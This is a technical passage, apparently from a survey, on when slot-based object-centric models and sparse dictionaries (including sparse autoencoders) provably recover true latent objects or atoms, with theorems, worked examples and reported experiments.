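$$0 = f^{(1)\prime\prime}\,\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1 + f^{(1)\prime}\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_1 + f^{(2)\prime\prime}\,\partial_1 v_2\,\partial_2 v_2 + f^{(2)\prime}\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_2.$$

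Here $f^{(1)\prime}$, $f^{(1)\prime\prime}$, $f^{(2)\prime}$ and $f^{(2)\prime\prime}$ are vectors with one entry per pixel. Sufficient nonlinearity means these four vectors are linearly independent, in which case all four coefficients must be zero. One of these zeros is $\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1 = 0$, so the first true number depends on only one of the learned numbers. The same is true of the second, and since $v$ is invertible, the two cannot both depend on the same learned number. The proof that linear ICA recovers non-Gaussian sources used the same technique, but with the log-density instead of the image.

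For larger slots, the first and second derivatives of all the $f^{(k)}$ must be linearly independent at every training scene. If there are two slots of two numbers each, there are four first derivatives and six second derivatives, so the image needs at least ten pixels. Real images have far more, so the condition is plausible but not guaranteed.

A linear generator always fails the condition, because its second derivatives are zero. The square with pixels $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$ is irreducible, so a compositional decoder of the right size recovers it. An additive decoder could mix the square's numbers with the circle's through any invertible matrix and still fit every image. Allowing more decoders therefore requires a stronger assumption about the generator.

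The calculation pairs true and learned slots separately for each scene, so the pairing could change between scenes. Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that the training scenes form a connected set and that each $f^{(k)}$ is one-to-one. If the training images fell into two separate groups, slot 1 could describe the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other. With these assumptions, the residual symmetry is the same as in the 2023 theorem of Brady and colleagues: the slots may be reordered, and each may be transformed by an invertible function. The objects may be statistically dependent, and many combinations may be missing from the training data, but the model must still have exactly as many latent numbers as the scene.

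Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two balls, comparing an additive decoder with an unrestricted one over ten random initialisations. Both reconstructed the images accurately. When the balls moved in two dimensions, the additive decoder scored 92.2 out of 100 for matching learned slots to true ones, and the unrestricted decoder scored 53.9. When the positions were also dependent, the scores were 99.9 and 78.1. They discarded images in which one ball covered the other, since an additive decoder cannot render them.

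### Interactions of higher order

Brady and colleagues (2024) unify these two theorems under the principle of *interaction asymmetry*, which is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. They measure complexity by derivatives of the generator. Two groups of latent numbers have no interaction if no pixel depends on both. Their interaction is at most first order if a pixel may depend on both but changing one group never alters the pixel's response to the other, so that every mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial z_i \partial z_j$ is zero. In general, for any $n \geq 1$, the interaction is of at most order $n$ if all derivatives of order $n+1$ that involve both groups are zero.

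Formally, the assumption is that, for some $n$, different slots interact at most to order $n$, while any two parts into which a slot is divided have an interaction of order $n+1$. This must hold at every scene and under any linear change of coordinates within the slots. For $n = 0$, the assumption is equivalent to compositionality and irreducibility. For $n = 1$, the generator is additive, and sufficient nonlinearity implies the remaining conditions. Brady and colleagues conjecture that these conditions do not imply sufficient nonlinearity, which would make their version of the additive theorem slightly more general.

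The proof supposes that a model spreads one object over two learned slots. The model is invertible, so the two slots together still contain everything about the object. Two parts of the object, now in different slots, have an interaction of order $n+1$. But the learned decoder allows interactions of at most order $n$ between slots, so it can't reproduce the images. The learned coordinates might make the interaction disappear, but a further rank condition on the derivatives, called *sufficient independence*, rules this out. This condition holds automatically when $n = 0$.

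The new case is $n = 2$. Suppose a pixel shows a fixed patch of wall whose value is the lamp's brightness $b$ times the wall's reflectance $r$. The mixed second derivative of $br$ is 1, so the generator isn't additive, but all third derivatives are zero. Brady and colleagues prove that every generator whose slots interact at most to order $n$ has the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{k} f^{k}(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

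where each $z^\alpha$ is a product of at most $n$ latent numbers and each $c_\alpha$ is a fixed image.

This form is too narrow to cover the paper's motivating example, a cylinder reflected in a cube. With $n = 2$, the mixed second derivative between two slots must be the same constant in every scene. A moving reflection violates this condition because a pixel depends jointly on the two objects only while the reflection passes over it. Occlusion violates it in the same way at the edge of the nearer object. Brady and colleagues expect their proof to extend to larger $n$, but they have carried it out only up to $n = 2$. They also acknowledge that $n$ is generally unknown, so in practice they penalise interactions between slots as far as accurate reconstruction allows.

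### A distribution over slots

*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) makes an assumption about the slots themselves and leaves the interaction between them unrestricted. It builds on Slot Attention, in which an encoder turns the image into feature vectors for its regions, and randomly initialised slots compete for these vectors over several rounds. After each round, a slot becomes a weighted average of the vectors it was assigned.

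The probabilistic version treats the slots as Gaussian clusters. For each image it computes the probability that each cluster produced each feature, uses these probabilities to re-estimate the clusters' means, variances and weights, and repeats. With $K$ slots and $M$ training images, averaging over the images gives a mixture of $MK$ Gaussians, which serves as the distribution of slots. The theorem assumes this mixture and a decoder that is piecewise affine, as networks with leaky ReLU units are, and that satisfies a weak one-to-one condition. Then if two such models produce the same distribution of images, their slots differ only by a reordering and an affine map:

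$$s = P(s'H + c),$$

where $P$ reorders the slots, $H$ is a matrix and $c$ is a shift.

An affine map leaves much less ambiguity than an arbitrary invertible function. It preserves straight lines, so if a slot in one model changes at a constant rate as a ball rolls, the matching slot in the other model does too. However, the theorem compares two fitted models, so it establishes statistical identifiability in the sense of Nelson and colleagues. It establishes structural identifiability only if the true generator belongs to the same model class, with real objects distributed as Gaussian clusters. No condition ties a cluster to the pixels of one object, so the link between clusters and objects has to come from the data and the encoder.

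The experiments also mostly measure agreement between runs. Kori and colleagues first built a toy dataset from five clusters of points in the plane, with three clusters present in each example. Repeated runs found the same arrangement, rotated, shifted or skewed, and slots from different runs had a correlation of 0.93 after reordering and the best affine map. On CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple solids, the correlation between runs was 0.66 for the probabilistic method and 0.56 for ordinary Slot Attention. On a second collection, ObjectsRoom, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.66. The probabilistic method scored higher on both, but well below the correlation of 1 that exact identifiability would give. The true properties were unavailable for both collections, so the scores do not establish whether the runs agree on the right variables.

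### Unseen combinations as a test

A model that fits the training images perfectly may not have found the true slots, and testing it on more images of the same kind won't show whether it has. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer et al.) adds a consequence that can be checked on other images. Its training scenes show every value of each object but not every combination. For example, a square and a circle might always appear at similar heights, so a high square with a low circle would be new.

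A compositional decoder still recovers the slots on the training scenes. If it is also additive, it renders the new combinations correctly. It has learned to render a high square from images where both shapes were high, and a low circle from images where both were low. Neither rendering depends on the other slot, so their sum is the correct image. Lachapelle and colleagues prove a similar result for additive generators, and in their experiment the additive decoder scored 89.5 on held-out images with both balls in the upper half, against 73.7 for the unrestricted decoder.

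The encoder is a separate problem. Training makes it invert the decoder on familiar images only, and it may misread an image of a high square and a low circle even though the decoder could draw that image. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a *compositional consistency* loss,

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{z'} \left\| \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \right\|^2,$$

where $z'$ combines slots that the encoder has inferred from different training images. The decoder renders this combination, and the encoder has to recover the slots it came from. Suppose the true generator is compositional and irreducible, the training scenes form a convex set, and the decoder is additive everywhere and compositional on the training codes. If the reconstruction loss and the consistency loss are then both zero, the autoencoder recovers the slots for every combination of objects, including those it never saw.

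To check the theorem, they trained an additive autoencoder with two slots of six numbers each on pairs of sprites. They used only the reconstruction loss for the first 100 epochs, then added the second loss for another 200. The models with the lowest values of both losses recovered slots best on unseen combinations. As in the 2023 experiments, the compositional contrast fell during training even though it was not part of the objective.

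They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. Its usual decoder gives each slot a mask and normalises the masks across slots with a softmax, so each slot's contribution depends on the others. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each slot makes the decoder additive. The last step replaces the random initial slots with fixed ones, so the encoder always gives the same output for the same image. The table shows the $R^2$ on unseen combinations, first for predicting the true slots from the learned ones and then for reconstructing the image.

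| Version of Slot Attention | Slot recovery | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same with fixed initial slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On familiar combinations, all four versions scored 0.99 on both measures. The additive decoder alone made no clear difference to recovery, given the standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05 for the first two scores. We would expect this if the encoder was encoding the new images incorrectly, and recovery improved when the consistency loss trained the encoder on those images.

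Anyone who wants to interpret slots would do well to withhold some combinations of objects from training and measure how well the model reconstructs images of them. This doesn't require knowing the objects' true properties. If reconstruction fails, either an assumption of the theorem is false or training stopped short of the optimum. The standard model's drop from 0.99 to 0.71 is a failure of this kind, and tests on familiar images would have missed it.

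Success is weaker evidence, because some wrong models also pass. The oversized model from the previous section, with slots $(a_1, a_2, b_1 + b_2)$ and $(a_1 + a_2, b_1, b_2)$, only copies pixels in and out. It therefore reconstructs every unseen combination perfectly and has a consistency loss of zero, although it mixes the objects. The error is visible in recombined images. If slot 1 comes from one scene and slot 2 from another, the square's third pixel no longer equals the sum of its first two, as it would in any real scene. Inspecting images with swapped slots is therefore worthwhile in addition to measuring their loss, especially since the Slot Attention models in the table had 16 numbers per slot for objects with five properties. In complex scenes, some swaps will look wrong even if the model separates objects correctly, for example when an image ends up with two background slots, as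 Wiedemer and colleagues note.

### Pretrained features in place of pixels

Slot models for photographs and video depart from all of these theorems in several ways, starting with what they reconstruct. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes DINOSAUR, a widely copied design that reconstructs image features computed by DINO, a pretrained vision network. For this design, the data $x$ in the theorems are feature vectors for image patches, and the generator renders the image and then applies DINO to it.

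Replacing pixels with DINO features as the data probably breaks compositionality, even where the image satisfies it. DINO is a vision transformer, which computes each patch's features using information from other patches, so the features of a patch on a cup may change when a nearby plate moves. Additivity is doubtful for the same reason. The features may also omit fine texture, which the slots then cannot recover.

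The usual scores measure mask quality, not this effect. Kori and colleagues tested their probabilistic slots in the DINOSAUR design on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs. With masks taken from the decoder, the average overlap between each object and its best-matching mask was 0.389, close to the 0.395 published for DINOSAUR. The method evidently works on photographs, but an accurate mask doesn't establish that the slot contains the properties of only one object. A more direct test would be to move one object in a synthetic scene and measure how much the features on the other objects change.

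### Transformer decoders and spare capacity

Many recent models also replace separate decoding of the slots with a transformer, such as SLATE's GPT-like decoder, which can draw on all the slots for every pixel. Brady and colleagues measured how sensitive each pixel is to each slot and derived two scores out of 100. The first assigns every pixel to the slot that affects it most and compares the resulting regions with the true objects. The second is the average share of a pixel's sensitivity that belongs to its main slot, which is 100 when each pixel depends on only one slot. The results below are averages over three runs on sprites that hardly interact, where the second score should be near 100.

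| Encoder and decoder | Penalty in training | Regions match objects | One slot per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, separate decoding | none | 89.2 | 91.4 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | none | 90.1 | 73.6 |
| Transformer, transformer | none | 80.5 | 57.0 |
| Transformer, transformer | interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 |
| Transformer, transformer | capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, transformer | both | 93.6 | 95.0 |

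In the first two rows, switching from separate decoding to the transformer decoder leaves the regions as good as before but makes many pixels depend on several slots. A score based on regions would miss this failure of the theorem's premise. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the same switch lowered the second score from 95.3 to 63.1. Some pixels in these scenes should depend on several slots, because the solids cast shadows and reflect one another. The model with separate decoding scored high because it didn't draw the reflections. The transformer with both penalties did draw them and scored 83.8.

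The interaction penalty pushes each pixel to attend to a single slot. It substitutes for the compositional contrast and takes less computation because it uses attention weights instead of derivatives. The capacity penalty comes from the variational autoencoder and discourages latent numbers from carrying information that the reconstruction doesn't need. The capacity penalty alone helped more than the interaction penalty alone, which lowered the first score on the CLEVR scenes from 92.7 to 79.2. These results fit the earlier finding that spare latent numbers let slots mix objects. But both scores are computed from the decoder's sensitivities, so they can't detect when a slot contains information about other objects that the decoder ignores.

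Designers also provide more slots than a scene has objects, whereas the decoder-based theorems assume a fixed number of slots $K$ equal to the number of objects. The extra slots can represent fragments of an object or of the background. The probabilistic method of Kori and colleagues can drop a slot whose mixture weight falls below a threshold. This removes empty slots, but a slot that represents a fragment of an object may have enough weight to stay.

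### Decoders that see the image

Some transformer decoders receive part of what they have to reconstruct. In Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, the decoder predicts each patch's features from the slots and the true features of the preceding patches. Every proof above requires the reconstruction to be a function of the slots alone, so none of them covers this decoder. It can get information about the scene from the preceding patches, so perfect reconstruction no longer forces the slots to contain all of it.

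Sabri and colleagues show how this affects position. They computed the slots from the first frame of a video, froze them, and used them to divide the next 36 frames into objects. With their decoder, which also sees image features, the overlap between masks and true objects fell by 1.4%. With two decoders that see only the slots, it fell by 19.5% and 14.7%, because those decoders kept drawing objects where the objects had been in the first frame. When they removed the image features from their decoder and retrained it, overlap on a collection of YouTube videos dropped from 62.8 to 40.0, so the gain depends on seeing the features and not on the transformer itself.

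They conclude that the slots encode what an object is and the decoder supplies its location. This is an advantage for tracking, but it fails the standard of the slot theorems, which require a recovered slot to determine all of its object's properties, including position. The experiment shows that the decoder doesn't need position from the slot, which is slightly weaker than showing that the slot doesn't contain it. Trying to predict an object's coordinates from its slot would settle whether the slot contains position.

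Diffusion decoders produce an image by gradually removing noise, guided by the slots. The noise can supply details that the slots leave out, so a convincing image is poor evidence that the slots are complete. This follows from how such decoders work, but the experiments described here don't measure how large the effect is.

### Video, occlusion and planning

None of the theorems covers ordinary occlusion, and Kori and colleagues did not study it. Video could help, because earlier frames may show a hidden object, but a theorem would then have to define the data as the whole sequence and include assumptions about how objects move.

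Sabri and colleagues offer indirect evidence that single frames are not enough. Updating the slots at every frame instead of freezing them raised overlap from 60.8 to 62.1, partly because objects that were blurred or half hidden at first became clearer. Their model also has trouble telling identical objects apart, a case that Lachapelle and colleagues exclude from their theory.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested slots in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change so that an agent can plan its actions. They took a slot encoder at several stages of its training, trained the same kind of world model on each version, and measured how often the agent succeeded at PushT, a task in which it pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. Success correlated at 0.96 with a score for separating objects and at 0.94 with mask overlap. On a second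 task, with cubes in three dimensions, the benefit levelled off early. Since the versions came from successive stages of training, their slots may have improved in ways other than the masks. The study also doesn't compare slots with the true properties of the objects, so the agent's success doesn't show that the slots recover those properties.

Its other comparison shows that good planning doesn't imply good slots. The success rate on PushT was 84.7% with an encoder that produces clean slots and 74.7% with an older encoder that splits objects across slots and mixes them with the background. But when Nazirjonov and colleagues gave the older system readings of the agent's own state and trained it to predict hidden slots from the others, its success rate rose to 85.3%, even though its slots still failed to separate the objects.

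## When a sparse dictionary is unique

The generator behind a sparse dictionary is far simpler than a renderer. It is $x = Az$, where the activation $x$ has $d$ dimensions and the columns of $A$ are the atoms $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The code $z$ is *$k$-sparse*, meaning at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. When there are more atoms than dimensions ($m > d$), $A$ has no inverse, so recovering $z$ from $x$ has to rely on sparsity.

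Uniqueness can fail in two ways. An activation may have several sparse codes even when the atoms are known, and if the atoms are unknown, several dictionaries may fit the same activations. A dictionary can have one problem without the other.

### One code for a known dictionary

Suppose two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation. Then $A(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, some set of $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent. Conversely, if $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent, moving half of the terms in their dependence equation to the other side gives two $k$-sparse codes for one activation. Codes are therefore unique exactly when every $2k$ atoms are linearly independent, which is called the *spark condition*. This requires $d \geq 2k$, so the number of active atoms can be at most half the number of dimensions.

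Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* that almost every matrix of the right size satisfies the condition. However, checking it for a particular dictionary is NP-hard. With 1,000 atoms and $k = 5$, a direct check would have to examine about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten atoms.

*Mutual coherence*, the largest absolute inner product $\mu$ between two different atoms of unit length, gives a test that needs less computation. For any $2k$ atoms, the matrix of their inner products has ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most $\mu$ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least $1 - (2k-1)\mu$. If this number is positive, the atoms are linearly independent. The test only compares pairs of atoms, but it is conservative. Any 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence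 of at least 0.0154 (the Welch bound), so the test can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 33 active atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of this size with 128 active atoms, so coherence can't show that their codes are unique, though they may well be.

Independence is also too weak once there is any error in the activations. Two atoms one degree apart are independent, yet raising the weight of one and lowering the weight of the other hardly changes the activation. The *restricted isometry* condition rules this out by requiring that $A$ roughly preserve the length of every $2k$-sparse vector. For uniqueness only the lower half matters:

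$$\|Av\| \geq \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } 2k\text{-sparse } v.$$

If two codes give activations that differ by $\epsilon$, the codes differ by at most $\epsilon/\gamma$. For two unit atoms at an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, $\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \cos\theta}$. At one degree, $\gamma$ is 0.012, so an error of 0.01 in the activation could change the code by 0.8. Random matrices satisfy the condition with high probability once $d \geq Ck\log(m/k)$ for some constant $C$, so a space of a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold a very large number of atoms. But trained atoms are not random, and a single pair of near-duplicates makes $\gamma$ tiny.

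### Three atoms in the plane

Now suppose the atoms are unknown. Let the true ones be $a_1 = (1,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1)$ and $a_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, and let one atom be active at a time. All the activations then lie on the horizontal axis, the vertical axis or the diagonal. Any other three-atom dictionary that reconstructs the data with one active atom per point needs an atom along each of these lines. The data therefore determine the atoms up to order, sign and length. If the atoms have unit length and the weights are never negative, as in most SAEs, only the order is undetermined.

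Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove uniqueness for any number of atoms when each data point is a multiple of a single atom. With one data point per atom, any other dictionary that fits the data this way must have an atom along each point's line. Two points can't share an atom because any two true atoms are linearly independent, so $m$ points determine $m$ atoms.

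The proof assumes that the data were generated sparsely from a dictionary, and three points can't test that assumption. Any three points on different lines through the origin fit a dictionary of three atoms, whether or not they came from one. A hundred points that all fall on three lines would be real evidence for the assumption.

With two active atoms per point, the activations fill the plane. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can reconstruct every point, but so can $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$, or any other two independent directions, so perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the atoms. Requiring non-negative weights doesn't make the dictionary unique either. It confines the data to the quadrant between $a_1$ and $a_2$, but any two directions that enclose this quadrant can reconstruct it.

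### Several active atoms in a larger space

When each activation combines two atoms ($k = 2$) in a space of four or more dimensions ($d \geq 4$), the activations lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms that occurs together. The plane spanned by $a_1$ and $a_2$ meets the plane spanned by $a_1$ and $a_3$ in a line, which gives the direction of $a_1$.

Hillar and Sommer's main theorem turns this picture into a guarantee for any $k < m$. They construct a set of

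$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

There is a set of $N$ $k$-sparse codes that guarantees uniqueness for every dictionary $A$ satisfying the spark condition. If another dictionary with $m$ atoms reconstructs all $N$ activations exactly from $k$-sparse codes, its atoms and codes match the originals up to order and scaling. This other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition, although the most general earlier theorem required it to. This matters in practice because nobody can check the condition for a large trained dictionary.

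The proof is a counting argument followed by repeated intersection. Each possible support $S$ gets $k\binom{m}{k}$ codes, any $k$ of which are independent. A second dictionary that fits the same activations has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, so at least $k$ of the activations from $S$ must share one of them. Those $k$ activations span the subspace of $S$, so the $k$ atoms in the shared support must span it too. Every subspace of the true dictionary is therefore also a subspace of the second. The spark condition ensures that two subspaces intersect only in the span of their shared atoms, so repeated intersection lowers the dimension by one at a time until only single lines are left.

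The atoms of a unique dictionary can still look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer used a random matrix to compress patches of natural images to half their dimension, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. Its atoms look like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches reveals the edge-like patterns familiar from sparse coding. The codes were therefore correct, which gives some support to the usual practice of interpreting an atom through the inputs that activate it.

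### Noise and missing combinations

The theorem requires exact reconstruction and every possible combination of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar relax both requirements. The data need to contain only some of the supports, provided that these have the *singleton intersection property*, meaning that for every atom, the supports that include it have no other atom in common. For example, if nine atoms are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and each activation combines the atoms of one row or one column, each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column, so six supports can replace the 84 possible ones. Each atom must also belong to the same number $r$ of supports (here $r = 2$), and the atoms in any two of the supports must together be linearly independent.

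Suppose another sparse dictionary of the same size reconstructs every noise-free activation to within $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, each of its atoms, after reordering and rescaling, lies within $C_1\epsilon$ of a true atom. The constant $C_1$ is larger when the subspaces spanned by different supports are nearly parallel and when codes that share a support vary little.

The three atoms in the plane show where such a bound comes from. If the data are $2a_1$, $2a_2$ and $2a_3$, with one active atom per point, the rescaled rival atoms are within $\epsilon/2$ of the true ones as long as $\epsilon$ is below about 0.77. At that value, a line midway between the horizontal axis and the diagonal passes within $\epsilon$ of both $2a_1$ and $2a_3$. The guarantee then fails because a single rival atom along that line could replace both $a_1$ and $a_3$.

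The bound is worst-case, so a few poorly reconstructed activations are enough to make it useless. Computing $C_1$ for a large dictionary is impractical in general, and the sample sizes are another obstacle.

| Guarantee | Sufficient samples | 10 atoms, 2 active | 1,000 atoms, 5 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for all dictionaries | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 4,050 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
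| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a given dictionary | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 135 | $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, fewer supports, with noise | $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ | 460 | $3 \times 10^{16}$ |

Peng and colleagues trained their much larger dictionaries on 90 million texts, less than 1/500,000 of even the smallest figure for 1,000 atoms. The theorems' figures are sufficient but may not be necessary. Both pairs of authors report computer experiments in which far less data was enough, so the theorems are better evidence that uniqueness is possible than of how much data it requires.

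Garfinkle and Hillar also allow the rival to have too many atoms, which is the usual situation with an SAE whose designer has to guess the size. If the rival has $\bar m > m$ atoms, the theorem still guarantees that it contains at least $m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$ of the true ones. Each extra atom lowers the guaranteed number by $r-1$, which is 1 for the grid but can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 atoms stand in a circle and each activation combines 32 neighbours, so that $r = 32$. If a rival has 32 extra atoms, the theorem guarantees only that it contains at least 8 of the true ones.

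One of the paper's examples shows that data can determine the dictionary even when some sparse codes are not unique. Let $a_1, \dots, a_5$ be the standard axes of a five-dimensional space, let $a_6 = a_1 + a_3 + a_5$, and let the data combine only neighbours in the circle 1, 2, …, 6. The theorem covers this case, so the data determine the dictionary. But $a_6 - a_1 = a_3 + a_5$, so the spark condition fails and the activation $a_6 - a_1$ has two 2-sparse codes. Someone who had found all the right atoms could still misidentify which of them were active.

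### Rivals of a different size

All of these results fix $k$ in advance, and an interpreter knows neither how many atoms a language model has nor how many are active at once. Peng and colleagues ask which dictionaries remain possible when both numbers may vary. They write $M$ for the number of true atoms and $K$ for the largest number active on any input, with $m$ and $k$ for the rival's. Both dictionaries must have unit atoms and non-negative codes and must satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition with the same $\gamma$, so here the rival does face a restriction. It counts as *efficient* if any one of these holds:

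- it has the same size and sparsity, $m = M$ and $k = K$;
- it has fewer active atoms, $k < K$, whatever its size;
- it has fewer atoms and less than twice as many active ones, $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

The theorem also requires the true codes to be *$K$-rich*. For every set of $K$ atoms, the codes that occur on that set must not fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. When $K = 2$, the points given by the two atoms' strengths must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. Any finite dataset fails this test when $K \geq 2$, since each point adds only one line, so richness describes an idealised, unlimited supply of inputs. It also makes the strong demand that every set of $K$ atoms occur together. If one atom stood for text wholly in French and another for text wholly in Japanese, no input would combine them.

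Under these assumptions, an efficient dictionary that rebuilds every input exactly is the true dictionary, up to the order of its atoms. No exact dictionary can have $k < K$, or both $m < M$ and $k < 2K$, because it would differ from the true one by definition. A smaller exact dictionary must therefore use at least $2K$ atoms for some inputs. The example of three atoms in the plane shows that this bound can't be improved. Each atom occurs alone, so $K = 1$. Without the diagonal atom, the other two still rebuild every input exactly, but a point on the diagonal needs both.

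To see why, suppose that a rival with $k < 2K$ is exact. Take a set $S$ of $K$ true atoms, and group the inputs that use $S$ by which $k$ rival atoms rebuild them. There are finitely many groups, and the codes in each group lie in the subspace of codes that its rival atoms can rebuild. By richness, at least one of these subspaces has dimension $K$, so a single choice of $k$ rival atoms rebuilds everything that $S$ can produce, including each atom of $S$ on its own. This excludes $k < K$, because $K$ independent atoms can't lie in a space of fewer than $K$ dimensions. If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the span of $S$ equals the span of the chosen rival atoms, and intersecting these spans for different $S$ isolates the atoms as before.

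The remaining case is a rival dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one. We link each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. Any group of up to $2K$ true atoms is linearly independent, so it is linked to at least as many rival atoms as there are true atoms in the group. A group of up to $K$ true atoms is linked to at most $2K - 1$ rival atoms, because the same choice of $k$ works for all of them. Peng and colleagues show that one can then pair each true atom with a different rival atom, so $m \geq M$.

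By Hall's theorem, such a pairing fails only if some group of true atoms has links to fewer rival atoms than it has members. A smallest such group must have more than $2K$ members. If one member is left out, the rest can be paired, and these pairs give a tree that connects the whole group. Each branch is a different rival atom with links to the true atoms at both ends. Some connected piece of the tree has exactly $2K$ branches and $2K + 1$ members. These members can be coloured black and white so that every branch joins a black one to a white one. The rarer colour has at most $K$ members, and every branch touches one of them. These $K$ or fewer true atoms would then have links to $2K$ rival atoms, one more than the limit.

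For larger savings the price is steeper. Peng and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of true atoms, an exact rival with more than $d$ atoms satisfies

$$k \geq 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a rival dictionary with a tenth fewer atoms than the true one would need at least 411 active atoms on some input. This bound comes from counting free parameters. A direction in $d$ dimensions has $d - 1$ free parameters, so a true dictionary of $M$ atoms has $M(d-1)$. A rival with $m$ atoms has $m(d-1)$, plus at most $k-1$ for each true atom it has to rebuild from up to $k$ of its own. If the rival's total is less than $M(d-1)$, such rivals can match only a negligible fraction of all possible true dictionaries.

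Peng and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that a language model has such atoms. They add that one might take a conclusion this strong as evidence against the premise, since SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. They answer this objection with a separate theorem about dictionaries too small to hold every atom. The more immediate limit on Theorem 1 is that it requires exact reconstruction. A trained SAE leaves some reconstruction error, and the theorem doesn't bound how far an almost exact dictionary can be from the true one.

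### Merged atoms, parents and children

Richness fails whenever some atoms depend on others. The plainest case is two atoms that always occur together. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who looks out of the same window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. If the two atoms always have equal strength, then

$$z\,a_{\text{tree}} + z\,a_{\text{sidewalk}} = z\,(a_{\text{tree}} + a_{\text{sidewalk}}),$$

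and a single atom for "sidewalktree" does the work of both. The merged dictionary is smaller, exact and no less sparse, but it has lost two true atoms. If the strengths vary separately, one merged atom isn't enough, but two suitable blends of the pair do as well as the originals. A tree standing alone would break the tie. The merged dictionary would have to describe it as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk", using two atoms where the true dictionary uses one.

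Hierarchies are a more common kind of dependence. Suppose a child atom $a_j$ is active only when its parent $a_i$ is, as an atom for jazz might be active only when an atom for music is. Then for any number $c$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + c z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - c\,a_i).$$

With strengths $z = (2, 1)$ and $c = 0.5$, the activation $2a_i + a_j$ equals $2.5\,a_i + (a_j - 0.5\,a_i)$, which uses a different child atom and a different strength for the parent. When music occurs without jazz, $z_j = 0$ and the code doesn't change. The rewritten code therefore never uses more atoms than the original. It would use more only if jazz could occur without music, because $(0, 1)$ would become $(0.5, 1)$.

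If the two true atoms are perpendicular, the new child direction is 27 degrees away from the true one. Restricted isometry limits this angle only loosely. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the condition on this pair alone would allow $c$ up to 1.13, which moves the child direction by almost 49 degrees.

For $c \geq 0$, parent and child are still active on exactly the same inputs as before, so a label based on when each atom is active survives the change. A negative $c$ can do more damage. If music and jazz always have equal strength when both are present, then $c = -1$ gives

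$$z\,a_i + z\,a_j = 0 \cdot a_i + z\,(a_j + a_i).$$

The music atom is now inactive whenever the text is about jazz. Sparsity favours this version because the code uses one atom instead of two. Interpretability researchers call this pattern *feature absorption*, and Peng and colleagues note that earlier work had studied the identity as a possible source of it. They exclude negative values of $c$ by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, in which case $z_i + c z_j$ would sometimes be negative.

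The singleton intersection property fails in these examples too, since every support that includes jazz also includes music. With enough data from each support, the supports that include jazz still determine the plane spanned by the two atoms. If music also occurs in enough combinations without jazz, the supports without jazz determine the music direction, and only the position of the jazz atom within the plane remains undetermined.

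### Recovering parts when the whole is out of reach

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies partial recovery of this kind. Despite the title, its theorems don't cover SAEs, because the generator $x = g(z)$ is smooth, nonlinear and one-to-one, so it can't have more hidden variables than observed dimensions. The sparsity also differs from that of an SAE. Training favours models in which few hidden variables affect each observed one, but any number of hidden variables may be active at once.

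In a simple example, one group of sensors responds to a voice and a piano, and another responds to the piano and a drum. The theorem compares the sets of hidden variables behind the two groups. The piano is in both sets, and the voice and the drum are each in only one. Zheng and colleagues assume that every combination of hidden values is possible, that the sensors respond nonlinearly enough to prevent dependencies from cancelling, and that the learned model has no more dependencies than the true one. Under these assumptions, the learned model has the same pattern of dependencies as the true one, up to relabelling, and the true piano variable is not a function of the learned voice or drum variables.

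The argument uses the chain rule. If the piano depended on some learned variable, every sensor that responds to the piano would also respond to that variable. The variable would then affect both groups, which only the learned counterpart of the piano does. By the same argument, the voice can't depend on the learned drum variable. If the groups also shared traffic noise, the piano and the noise could be mixed with each other, but not with the voice or the drum.

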